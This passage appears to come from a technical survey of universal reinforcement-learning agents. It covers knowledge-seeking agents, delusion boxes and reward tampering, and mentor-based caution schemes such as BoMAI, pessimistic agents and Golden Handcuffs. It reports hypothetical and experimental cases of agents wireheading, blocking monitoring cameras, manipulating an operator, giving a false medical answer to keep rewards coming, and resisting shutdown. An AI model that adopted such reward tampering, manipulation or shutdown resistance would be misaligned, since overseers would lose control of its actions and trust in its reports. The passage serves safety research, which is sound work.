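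Suppose the robot gives a 60% probability to a model with dust under the sofa and 40% to one without. It uses only the more probable model, so it counts the floor as dirty, with a utility of 0. It could now take a blurred photograph that always looks clean if there is no dust, and looks clean 65% of the time if there is. A clean-looking photograph would raise the probability of the dust-free model to just over 50%, and the robot would switch to it. Under its current model, this has a 65% chance, so taking the photograph raises the robot's expected utility from 0 to 0.65 without removing any dust.

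An agent that averages over both models gains nothing from the photograph, because exact Bayesian updating keeps its expected probability of a clean floor at 40%. But if some observations reliably made a neural network too optimistic, an agent that scored plans by its later beliefs would have a reason to seek them out.

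## Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

An agent that values modelled outcomes needs a utility function that refers to the right part of its model, such as the part that represents dirt on the floor. A knowledge-seeking agent avoids this problem by maximising the information it expects to gain about which environment it is in. This goal doesn't refer to any particular part of the world, so designers don't need to provide a reward channel or define a clean floor.

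*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward, as a model of intelligence that works without a teacher and tries only to explore its whole world as well as possible.

### Surprise and information

The agent keeps AIXI's Bayesian mixture and planning method but replaces the reward. Let $\xi(e)$ be the probability that the mixture gives to a percept $e$ just before it arrives, leaving out the history and the action for brevity. *AIXIjs* describes two versions of the 2011 objective, called Square and Shannon:

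$$u_{\text{Square}}(e) = -\xi(e), \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}(e) = -\log_2 \xi(e)$$

Both are higher for less likely percepts. In deterministic environments, this measures learning, because each candidate environment predicts exactly one percept and an unlikely percept therefore rules out candidates that hold most of the weight.

If environments can be random, a percept may be unlikely merely by chance. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, therefore defined a new agent, KL-KSA, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a single step, the expected utility of an action is

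$$\sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_e \nu(e) \log_2 \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $\nu(e)$ is the probability that candidate $\nu$ gives to the percept. The inner sum is zero if $\nu$ makes the same predictions as the mixture, so an action is valuable only if the candidates disagree about what will follow. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, this equals the expected fall in the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_\nu w_\nu \log_2 w_\nu$. The entropy is one bit for two equally likely candidates and zero once the agent is certain.

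The Shannon and KL objectives differ by a single term:

$$\text{expected surprise} = \text{expected information} + \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \text{Ent}(\nu)$$

Here $\text{Ent}(\nu)$ is the randomness that would remain in the next percept if the agent knew that $\nu$ was true. The Shannon agent maximises the left side, while the KL agent maximises only the first term on the right. In deterministic environments the last term is zero, so the two agents have the same goal.

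### A button, a coin and a television

Suppose a robot has two equally likely hypotheses about a button. Under one, pressing it always lights a lamp, and under the other, it never does. The room also contains a coin that the robot knows to be fair, a television that shows one of 1,024 equally likely pictures at each step, and a delusion box. The table gives the expected utility of each action.

| Action | Square | Shannon (bits) | KL (bits) |
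|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button for the first time | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Press it again | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the box to show a chosen percept | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss the coin | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Watch the television | −0.001 | 10 | 0 |

The first press of the button shows which hypothesis is true, so a second press adds no information. The chosen percept adds none either, because both hypotheses predict it with certainty. The coin surprises the robot at every toss, so the Square and Shannon agents prefer the television to the button and value the thousandth picture as much as the first. The tosses don't change the weights of the hypotheses, however, because both give the coin the same odds.

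Some experiments produce both noise and information. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.75, and one toss has an expected surprise of 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.5 bits is noise and 0.31 bits is information about which kind of coin it is.

An agent's behavior also depends on what it seeks information about. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent seeking information about the present *state* of the world can keep throwing a die forever, since it gains about 2.6 bits each time it sees which number came up. The KL agent seeks information about which *environment* is the true one, so it gains no information from throwing a die it knows to be fair.

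The early objective can also fail without a noisy percept if the prior allows environments to end. In an example from *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), action α returns a different percept in each of two environments but has a 90% chance of ending the interaction first. Action β returns the same percept in both and has a 50% chance of ending it. If the agent leaves the probability of ending out of its calculation, α scores 0.43 and β scores 0.5, so the agent chooses β, which teaches it nothing. Rescaling the percept probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this, because α then scores one bit and β scores zero.

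Orseau and colleagues prove that the KL agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may stop exploring once its current policy seems good enough.

### Why the agent has no use for a delusion box

Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, asked Orseau why some agents would wirehead but a knowledge-seeking agent would not. Orseau replied that an agent cannot give itself new knowledge by manipulating its surroundings, because it already knows what it would put there. He thought seeking knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with that property, but he was not sure.

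Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the delusion box. Their agent has the utility $-\xi(h)$, where $h$ is the whole history up to the end of its horizon. If the box shows a percept the agent chooses, every environment with such a box produces that percept. Using the box therefore lets the agent rule out environments without one, but it doesn't help the agent tell the others apart.

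Suppose 1,024 environments have a box and share 1/8 of the prior weight equally. Using the box cannot bring $\xi(h)$ below 1/8 (3 bits), however long the agent does it. The agent could instead observe the world behind the box and narrow the candidates down to one, with a weight of 1/8,192 (13 bits), so it leaves the box off.

Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent will not use the box consistently. Trying it once may be a useful experiment, since the result shows whether the box exists. Their argument is about an agent that already knows how its environment works, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. It also assumes deterministic environments. If the box could display the output of a physical noise source, a Square or Shannon agent would have a reason to use it. Orseau acknowledges in the interview that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and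 that one could call this self-delusion.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent rewarded for correct predictions, unlike a knowledge-seeking agent, would program the delusion box to produce an easily predicted sequence, because observations from the real world might cause errors. Designers who want an agent to understand its environment therefore have to reward it for reducing its uncertainty rather than for accuracy.

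The knowledge-seeking agent still has a reason to protect itself. When Ring and Orseau store its code in the environment, it has to prevent anything from overwriting that code to keep choosing informative actions. They show that it doesn't become a pure survival agent, since staying alive provides no information by itself. But it might still resist people who try to switch it off, even though it has no incentive to falsify its percepts.

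### Comparing the agents in a gridworld

*AIXIjs* tested all three agents in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. In one test, a tile beside the starting position produced random percepts from a large set. The Square and Shannon agents stayed there, while the KL agent ignored the noise and explored the maze.

Another test used a maze with one dispenser and no noisy tile. The dispenser gave a reward with probability 0.75 at each step that the agent stood on it. Each agent had one of two world models. The first assumed a single dispenser at an unknown location, and the second modeled each tile independently. The table shows the percentage of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps, as the mean and standard deviation over 50 runs.

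| Agent | Single dispenser | Independent tiles |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

With the first model, an agent has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser. Every action then has zero value to the KL agent, so it moves at random. The other two agents stay on the dispenser because its irregular rewards are the only noise left in the maze. With the second model, finding the dispenser gives no information about the other tiles, so the KL agent keeps exploring until it has seen nearly all of them.

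The Shannon agent did worse than the Square agent with the second model, probably because its utility has no upper limit. The planner, like the one in MC-AIXI-CTW, scales values by the range of possible utilities, but no fixed range works for the Shannon agent because its utility keeps growing as events get rarer.

With the first model, the Square and Shannon agents earned more reward on average than a reward maximiser with the same prior and planner, even though the reward maximiser should have done at least as well. *AIXIjs* mentions a planner bug as a possible but implausible cause, and the result remains unexplained. This makes the exact scores less reliable, but the attraction to noise follows from the formulas anyway.

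### An agent without a task

A knowledge-seeking cleaning robot would clean only if it expected to learn something by cleaning. It might just as readily empty its bin onto the floor to see how the dirt scatters. People could use its discoveries, but could choose what it investigates only by changing its prior or its set of candidate environments.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, combines knowledge-seeking with reward. It calculates how much information it could gain in the near future. If this exceeds a threshold, which shrinks over time, it explores for a while as the KL agent would. Otherwise it takes the action that AIXI would take. Unlike a purely knowledge-seeking agent, BayesExp has an incentive to tamper with its reward, and because it explores more than AIXI, it is more likely to find a way to do so.

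AIXI explores less than knowledge-seeking agents do. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second has a 50% chance of never giving any reward; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. At the start, trying the second action has an expected discounted average reward of 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for the first. After a failed attempt at step 100, the expected average for another attempt is at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even if the action would have begun to give reward at step 101.

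### Exploration that cannot be undone

Cohen and colleagues prove that agents that never give up in this way face a different problem. They study "asymptotically optimal" agents, which in any computable environment eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are. They assume that no course of action in the real environment brings nearly the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, such as the agent's destruction, it is certain that either the event happens or the agent permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to cause it. They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because losing that ability in the real world would mean losing many others too.

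The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every sequence of actions. Suppose it tried some sequence only ten times. Some computable environment looks identical up to that point but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh attempt. An agent that never made this attempt would fail in that environment, which contradicts the assumption that it succeeds in all computable environments.

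The agent will therefore repeat any dangerous sequence for as long as it can. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%.

Permanently seizing the reward channel would violate the assumption about maximum reward. However, Cohen and colleagues note that even when that assumption fails, their results hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents, including BayesExp, which follows the knowledge-seeking policy during its bursts of exploration. Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more.

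The theorem is about reward-seeking agents and doesn't directly apply to a pure knowledge-seeker. Orseau and colleagues show that the KL agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, since a trap would cut off its supply of information. But this protects people and things only while the agent can still learn from them. Suppose a robot could learn 20 bits by reading the books in a library and one bit by burning them. If it has time for both, it will read the books first and then burn them, because they contain nothing new to read and burning them still provides one bit.

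### False information in learned models

The exact KL objective takes a lot of computation. In *AIXIjs*, the worst-case planning time grows with the square of the number of candidate environments. A neural network usually has no explicit list of candidates. Researchers therefore reward agents for something easier to measure that tends to accompany learning, but an agent may be able to earn this reward without learning anything.

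The simplest substitute for reward is prediction error, and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) studies its main weakness in a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell shows a pattern of 200 binary pixels, which stays fixed in one half of the grid and is random on every visit in the other. A perfect model would have no error in the fixed half, but in the random half it could do no better than guess 0.5 for every pixel. This gives an error of $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$, which training cannot reduce, so an agent that seeks error always has a reason to visit the random half.

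Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, and it is the neural-network version of the Shannon agent's television. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one the agent can turn on with a remote control. With the remote control, the agent can produce its own surprises, much as a reward maximiser can produce its own reward with a delusion box.

Rewarding improvement in prediction should solve this, because predictions of random pixels never improve. But *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) shows that measuring improvement requires testing the model again on transitions it has already seen. The prediction errors of an in-context learner, which learns from the history it reads without changing its parameters, do not in general provide this second test. A learned universal predictor is an in-context learner, so this limitation matters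 for approximations of AIXI.

Another common method trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign of ignorance. In principle, the networks would all learn that a fair coin has even odds, and would then agree. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that disagreement instead depends on how the networks were trained. If the training objective fully determines the predictions, the networks agree even where real uncertainty remains. If it doesn't, the disagreement comes from their random starting points. In one case that the paper analyses mathematically, the estimated variance is wrong by a factor of

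$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ is the spread of the prior and $\alpha$ is a training setting that has nothing to do with the evidence. If $\alpha$ is three times $\tau$, the agent overestimates the variance ninefold. If it is a tenth of $\tau$, the agent sees only 1% of it.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement among five versions of a world model tracked their actual errors. The correlation was 0.678 when actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when actions were random. Disagreement therefore predicted error where the training data had good coverage, but an exploring agent most needs that signal where coverage is poor.

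Current planners use related signals. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) samples several futures from one model and gives plans a bonus for the spread between them. It describes this as a practical exploration bonus, not an estimate of entropy. The spread could also be wide where the world itself is random. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when some states are noisier than others, measures of predictive uncertainty mix this noise with the model's ignorance.

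Exact Bayesian updating limits the total information an agent can expect to gain. With two equally likely hypotheses, the limit is one bit, however long the agent explores. Substitutes for exact updating, such as measuring disagreement between neural networks, have no such limit. Suppose a robot's networks keep disagreeing about reflections in a window, and each look adds 0.1 bits of spurious information gain. After 100 looks, the total would be 10 bits. The robot could also use a delusion box to increase this total, by programming it to show whichever images its networks disagree about most.

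## Agents that keep the reward but act cautiously

A knowledge-seeking agent has no task, so some researchers keep reward as the goal and change how the agent pursues it. Their agents either count reward over too short a period for some kinds of tampering to be worthwhile, or give a low value to plans that nobody has tried. They also rely on a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose actions for the agent.

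### A sealed room and a short horizon

Cohen and colleagues designed the boxed agent BoMAI to run on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. The agent counts only the rewards in the current episode. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. BoMAI would therefore earn no reward from anything it persuaded the operator to do outside the room.

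This works only if the agent's world model treats those rewards as final. After the operator leaves, the rewards are still stored in the computer's memory. A model in which the reward is the stored number, rather than the number the operator typed, would fit all past data as long as nobody had altered the memory. An agent with this model might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory.

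BoMAI plans with its single most probable model, so its prior has to favour the right one. Cohen and colleagues reduce a model's weight by a constant factor for each memory cell it uses during an episode. A model that simulates the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that simulates it only afterwards. If each cell halves the weight and simulating the outside world during the episode takes 100 extra cells, the weight falls by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

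They prove that, with a probability that approaches 1 as the memory penalty gets harsher, BoMAI eventually uses only models that give it no reason to influence the outside world. The proof assumes that:

- the true environment is among the candidates;
- every sufficiently accurate model that does give such a reason needs more memory than the true environment;
- the room lets no information out, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

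As evidence for the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues found that memory use increased with the size of the environment among programs with above-median scores on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard. This is weak support, because none of those programs had to choose between explanations of its own reward. The theorem also doesn't cover the period before the agent settles on a safe model. They expect BoMAI to learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it could make elaborate plans for the outside world.

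The operator is also part of the reward channel, and the room does not protect the operator. In the forum discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Wei Dai objected that BoMAI would manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward, if it could. Dai saw a greater than 90% chance that hypnosis or something similar would be the best strategy if episodes and answers were long enough. Michael Cohen, BoMAI's lead designer, agreed that nothing guarantees what happens to the operator, but argued that people could safely adjust the set-up after such a failure because the agent would have no goals outside the room. Dai replied that a persuasive but harmful idea might still spread once the operator left.

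The short horizon can also encourage false answers. In another of Dai's examples, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI has a reason to say no, because the operator would otherwise leave and the rewards would stop.

### Judging a plan by its worst plausible outcome

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent doesn't depend on one model winning. It ranks its candidate environments by their current weights and collects them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a share $\beta$, such as 95%. With $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ for this set, the agent follows the policy

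$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h)$$

For each policy, the agent finds the environment in the set where that policy would earn the least reward, then picks the policy with the best worst case.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that this caution discourages wireheading. Suppose operators reward an agent by typing numbers at a keyboard. In the benign model, the reward is how satisfied the operators are, while in the tampering model it is whatever number someone types. The two models fit the same data, as the box and camera explanations do.

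Suppose that honest work earns 0.5 per step under both models and that the agent adds up its reward over 100 steps. It could instead seize the keyboard and type a 1. If the tampering model is correct, the agent can do this at every step, for a total of 100. If the benign model is correct, the agent gets 0 for one step and then returns to work, for a total of 49.5.

| Weight of the benign model | Honest work | Test, averaged over both models | Test, worst case in a 95% set | Pessimistic agent |
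|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 64.7 | 49.5 | Works |
| 10% | 50 | 95.0 | 49.5 | Works |
| 3% | 50 | 98.5 | 100 | Tests |

An ordinary Bayesian agent runs the test in all three cases. The pessimistic agent refuses in the first two, though by a margin of only half a unit of reward. In the third, the tampering model alone has 97% of the weight, so the set excludes the benign model and the pessimistic agent runs the test.

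Raising $\beta$ to 99% would include the benign model again, but an accident could remove it permanently. For example, if an object fell on the keyboard and entered a high reward while the operators were unhappy, the benign model would have predicted the wrong number and could lose all its weight. An approximate agent such as MC-AIXI-CTW might never have a benign model in the first place, because its context trees can't directly represent the operators' satisfaction.

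The informal argument also assumes that tampering lowers the agent's reward under the benign model. But with a delusion box, an agent can tamper and work in the same step. If the operators didn't mind the tampering, the worst case would be 50 whether or not the agent tampered, and the pessimistic agent would be indifferent.

### Unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter's main theorem avoids this problem by assuming a much larger set of candidates. For an event $E$ that has never happened, the candidates include a copy of the true environment that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until $E$ happens, the copy and the true environment fit the agent's experience equally well, so the copy's weight remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true environment's weight. While the copy is in the set, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does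 something else or, if every action has a worst-case value of 0, asks its mentor to choose.

The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ before its mentor does is at most

$$\frac{1 - \beta}{c_E\, w_\mu}$$

where $w_\mu$ is the starting weight of the true environment. Suppose $w_\mu$ is 0.5 and the copy's program is ten bits longer than the original's, so that $c_E$ is about 1/1,024. To keep the probability below 1%, $\beta$ must be at least about 0.999995. The starting weight of a complicated environment would normally be far smaller than 0.5. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising it by letting the mentor choose all the actions for an initial period.

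The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. But a program must be able to detect from the agent's history and next action whether $E$ is happening, within the same time and memory limits as the candidates. The true environment must be among the candidates, and its rewards must always be above some positive minimum.

An agent that avoids everything new would learn little by itself, so it sometimes asks its mentor to act. To decide when, it samples one world model and one guess at the mentor's policy from its current beliefs. It hands over control when the sampled mentor would earn more in the sampled world, by a randomly drawn margin, than the agent would earn in its own worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor, while the probability of asking approaches zero. The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example,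 the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect from an agent that simply maximises expected reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's candidate environments allow rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes a new plan could raise its reward only slightly but lower it a great deal.

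Suppose that $L$ is 999 and that cleaning earns 0.9 per step. Tampering could raise this to at most 1. If the agent gives tampering a probability $f$ of leading to $-L$ on every later step, its value per step is at most

$$1 \cdot (1 - f) - L f = 1 - 1{,}000 f$$

A risk above 1 in 10,000 is therefore enough to make cleaning the better choice.

The agent hands control to a mentor for the next action if its best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less. With $L$ at 999, it always does so when every plan carries at least a 0.2% risk of permanent disaster, and it may do so at lower risks. The agent also hands over control at random times, for longer periods, to learn from what the mentors do.

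The safety theorem uses a property of the universal prior. The candidates include environments that agree with all past experience up to some moment and give $-L$ from then on. These environments have more weight if a short program can pick out that moment, such as the first time a thread touches the light beam. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that decides, from the history and latest action, whether $E$ has just occurred. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant $C$, the same for every event, such that if

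$$L \geq 2^{K(E) + C}$$

then the agent's own reward-maximising policy never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so. If a mentor does cause $E$, the agent immediately gives control to a mentor, who could shut it down. Every extra bit in the description of the event doubles the $L$ required, and twenty extra bits multiply it by about a million.

The protection weakens as an event becomes familiar. The agent's own policy can cause the $n$th occurrence of $E$ only if

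$$n \log_2^2(n + 1) > L \cdot 2^{-K(E) - C}$$

If $L$ is sixteen times the minimum, this first becomes possible at the fourth occurrence. If a mentor had put a thread in the beam three times, perhaps to test the sensor, the agent could then be free to do it a fourth time.

The theorem assumes a full universal prior and exact calculation of expected reward. Unlike the 2020 bound, it does not get weaker when the true environment is complicated. It covers only events that a program can detect from the agent's actions and percepts. "A thread touches the beam" may qualify if the thread is visible to the robot's camera, but "the reward no longer reflects the cleaning" depends on facts that may never appear in the history.

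### What the caution costs

Mentors may have to choose many of the agent's actions for a long time. In Ebtekar and Cohen's performance theorem, the agent starts a random mentor period at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, lasting $\ln t / (6(1 - \gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, mentors would still choose about 70% of actions after a million steps, and about 4% after a trillion. The agent matches or outperforms its best mentors on all but a vanishing share of steps, as long as the true rewards are never negative.

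The mentors must also be safe in whatever situation they inherit from the agent or from one another. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that an agent could build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control might be unable to stop that successor.

Neither cautious agent can tell harmful new events from useful ones. If no mentor can cure a disease, the agent curing it would be unprecedented, and a large enough $L$ rules that out along with the catastrophes. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

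A less demanding approach would be to train a predictor of the mentor and penalise the agent for departing from its predictions. Language model developers commonly use such a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that it is unreliable for an advanced agent when the predictor is a Bayesian model of a trusted policy. Such a predictor is uncertain about what the mentor would do, so the penalty for a bad action can be small. If it gives the first step of a tampering plan a probability of 1/1,024, the penalty for taking that step is only 10 bits, while the extra reward may continue indefinitely. They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, although the systems of the time were too weak to show the exact failure. They propose replacing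 "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

### Deferring with an approximate predictor

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, so a practical version would have to estimate its values with a learned model. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) asks under what conditions such an agent would still hand over control at the right moments.

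Let $F$ be the ideal predictor's value for the best available plan, and let $\theta$ be the threshold for deferring, which is −1 in Golden Handcuffs. Suppose that for every policy the agent considers, the learned and ideal predictors differ by at most $b$ in the probability they give to any set of possible futures. Returns range from $-L$ to 1, so this difference can change a value by up to $(L + 1)b$. If the planner may also fall short of the best plan by up to $\zeta$, the two predictors are sure to lead to the same decision when

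$$|F - \theta| > (L + 1)b + \zeta$$

With $L$ at 999, $b$ at 0.001 and perfect planning, the right-hand side is 1, so the decisions are guaranteed to agree only if $F$ is below −2 or above 0. $F$ can never exceed 1, which is 2 above the threshold. Once $b$ reaches 0.002, the formula therefore never guarantees that the learned agent will correctly keep control.

Designers could raise the threshold to $\theta + (L + 1)b$ so that the agent defers whenever the ideal agent would, but with $b$ at 0.002 the threshold would be 1 and the agent would always defer. The safety theorem requires $L$ to double for each extra bit in the description of an event, so the predictor's error would have to halve each time to keep the same margin. Suwandi cautions that this doesn't prove a larger $L$ makes a real agent less safe, because changing $L$ also changes the values and the policies.

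The error may also be much larger in unusual situations than it was on average in training. If a history had probability $p$ in training, the prediction error after that history can be up to $1/p$ times the total training error. In one of Suwandi's examples, a rare percept appears with probability $p$. The ideal predictor is then certain that the next percept will be 0, while the learned predictor gives 0 and 1 equal odds, an error of 1 bit. The total training error is $p$ bits, or 0.001 bits if the rare percept appears once in a thousand episodes. A first opportunity to tamper may be such a rare history, and the result doesn't bound the error after histories that never occurred in training.

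Even if the learned agent defers exactly when the ideal agent does, it may not avoid the same events. Suwandi gives an example with two equally likely environments. Action A earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, while action B does the reverse. The ideal predictor assigns both actions a value of 0.5, and its planner breaks the tie by choosing A. The learned predictor assigns B a slightly higher value, so its planner chooses B. With a threshold of 0, neither agent defers. If the first environment is the real one and a reward of 0 counts as failure, the learned agent always fails, while the ideal agent never does.

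The learned agent isn't worse on average, because the results reverse in the second environment. The example is also consistent with Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, which concerns exact prediction. But the training error in the example can be arbitrarily small, so better prediction alone would not fix the problem. An approximate version of Golden Handcuffs would need a separate guarantee about the actions the agent takes while it is in control.

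## Experiments that offer agents a way to tamper

Most theorems about tampering describe agents that calculate exactly. Several researchers have instead built small agents, given them a shortcut to reward and recorded how they behaved. The results depend heavily on what each agent knew about the shortcut beforehand.

### A tile that sets every reward to the maximum

*AIXIjs* also includes a wireheading demonstration, in which a reward maximiser searches a maze for a reward dispenser. The agent loses a little reward when it moves and more when it bumps into a wall. Stepping on a blue tile alters the agent's sensors so that every later percept carries a reward of about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that the programming language can safely handle.

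The agent plans six steps ahead with the same kind of tree search as MC-AIXI-CTW. It first explores the maze to find the dispenser. When the blue tile comes within six steps, the agent stops looking for the dispenser and goes straight to the tile. After that, every action earns the same enormous reward, so the agent has no reason to do anything useful.

John Aslanides, who wrote the software, gave this agent a mixture of ready-made gridworlds instead of having it learn a world model from scratch. Each gridworld is a copy of the real maze with the dispenser on a different tile. The agent is unsure only of the dispenser's location, and every candidate already predicts what the blue tile does. Aslanides avoided context trees because they would have learned too slowly for a practical demonstration.

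The size of the tampered reward also makes the decision very one-sided. A dispenser gives at most 100 per step, or 600 over six steps. Even if the agent gave the blue tile only a one-in-a-trillion chance of working, one step of tampered reward would have an expected value of 10,000. The demonstration therefore confirms that the decision rule works as expected, but it doesn't test closer decisions, where losing a few steps of honest reward could outweigh the gain from tampering.

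Even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can miss a delayed reward. In another *AIXIjs* test, one action always gave a reward of 4, while another gave nothing until the agent had chosen it for about six steps in a row, and then gave 1,000. The agent found the best policy with a horizon of six steps or more, but not with a shorter one. The result also depended on the planner's exploration constant $C$. At 0.01, the planner tried too few alternatives and missed the large reward. Between 0.05 and 0.5 it found the best policy, and at 1 or above it found the large reward unreliably. An agent could miss a way to tamper that would increase its reward for the same reasons.

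### Four versions of the tile

Majha and colleagues extended the demonstration with three more kinds of blue tile, based on their causal diagrams of an agent's parts:

| What the tile changes | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | Every reward that arrives is the maximum |
| Reward function | The function gives the maximum reward to every state |
| Observation signal | The agent sees reward dispensers all around it, wherever it goes |
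| Observation function | Every location produces the observation of a dispenser |

In the last two versions, the reward depends on what the agent observes, so seeing false dispensers raises its reward. The agents used all four kinds of tile, as the diagrams predicted.

The grids were between 7 and 20 cells wide. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the shortcut, but they took it consistently once their planning horizon was long enough. This supports the view that limited planning is a weak safeguard, although Majha and colleagues give no success rates that would show how quickly tampering increases with the horizon.

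The four versions differ little for the agent, because it again knows the position of everything except the dispenser. Its model predicts that stepping on the tile will lead to high rewards, whichever part of the program the tile changes. The designers built the shortcut into a hand-made set of candidate environments, so no agent had to discover tampering through a general learned model. Everitt and Hutter's toy experiment on value reinforcement learning had a similar limitation. A more direct test would be to give an agent with context trees or a neural network some indirect evidence about the tile, and check whether it works out the tile's effect before stepping on it.

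### Learners that find the shortcut by trial and error

Agents that learn without a world model can find shortcuts that nobody has described to them. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that learns from stored experience. Their gridworlds included three with a false source of reward:

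- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, much like a delusion box.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to 10, while a diamond still pays 1.
- In Box Moving, the agent should move a box upward, but one tile pays a spurious reward of 5.

DDQN learned to exploit the false reward in all three. In a simulated robot arm, a related method called TD3 found a hidden button that gave a reward of 50 once the arm had spent 15 consecutive frames in a small region, even though random movement was unlikely to trigger it.

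Opryshko and colleagues then added a check based on the principle of judging changes by the agent's present values. When a reward differs from what the agent's learned reward model predicted, the agent trains two copies of itself for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It scores the behaviour of each copy by

$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n, a_n)$$

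Here $R$ is the current reward model, $Q$ is the current estimate of all reward from step $n$ onward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent keeps the new experience only if learning from it doesn't lower the score. In Rocks and Diamonds, a copy that learns from the altered reward starts collecting rocks. The current reward model still assigns rocks a low reward, so the agent discards the experience.

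Over ten runs per task, this agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the scores are always within $\epsilon$ of the true return, the agent rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. But accurate scores depend on experience without tampering. Without initial training in a version of Box Moving that lacked the shortcut, the agent tampered just as DDQN did. After 300 steps of such training, it avoided the shortcut in every run.

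In Tomato Watering, the check worked only when the experimenters supplied a model that still tracked the tomatoes' real state after the agent had used the bucket. An approximate AIXI agent would have to learn such a model from percepts that the bucket can falsify.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) changed the horizon instead. In their Camera Dropbox gridworld, a camera monitors an agent on a 4 × 4 board. If the agent blocks the camera with a box, it avoids a penalty and can score twice. As they lengthened the horizon, the agent found the tampering solution more often, but its performance also tended to improve.

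Their proposed remedy combines a short horizon with approval from an overseer who judges each action's long-term effects. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined their released results. An agent trained with ordinary PPO tampered in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With the short horizon and a perfect overseer, the agent never tampered and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

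Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a trained classifier. In the best run, the agent never tampered, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so a fully trained agent might still learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

### A reset action that prevents learning

An option to tamper can ruin an agent's performance even when the reward doesn't favour abandoning the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained PPO agents on DoorKey, a small navigation task in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Besides the task reward, the agents received an internal reward for relieving three needs: to see something new, pick up an object and open a door.

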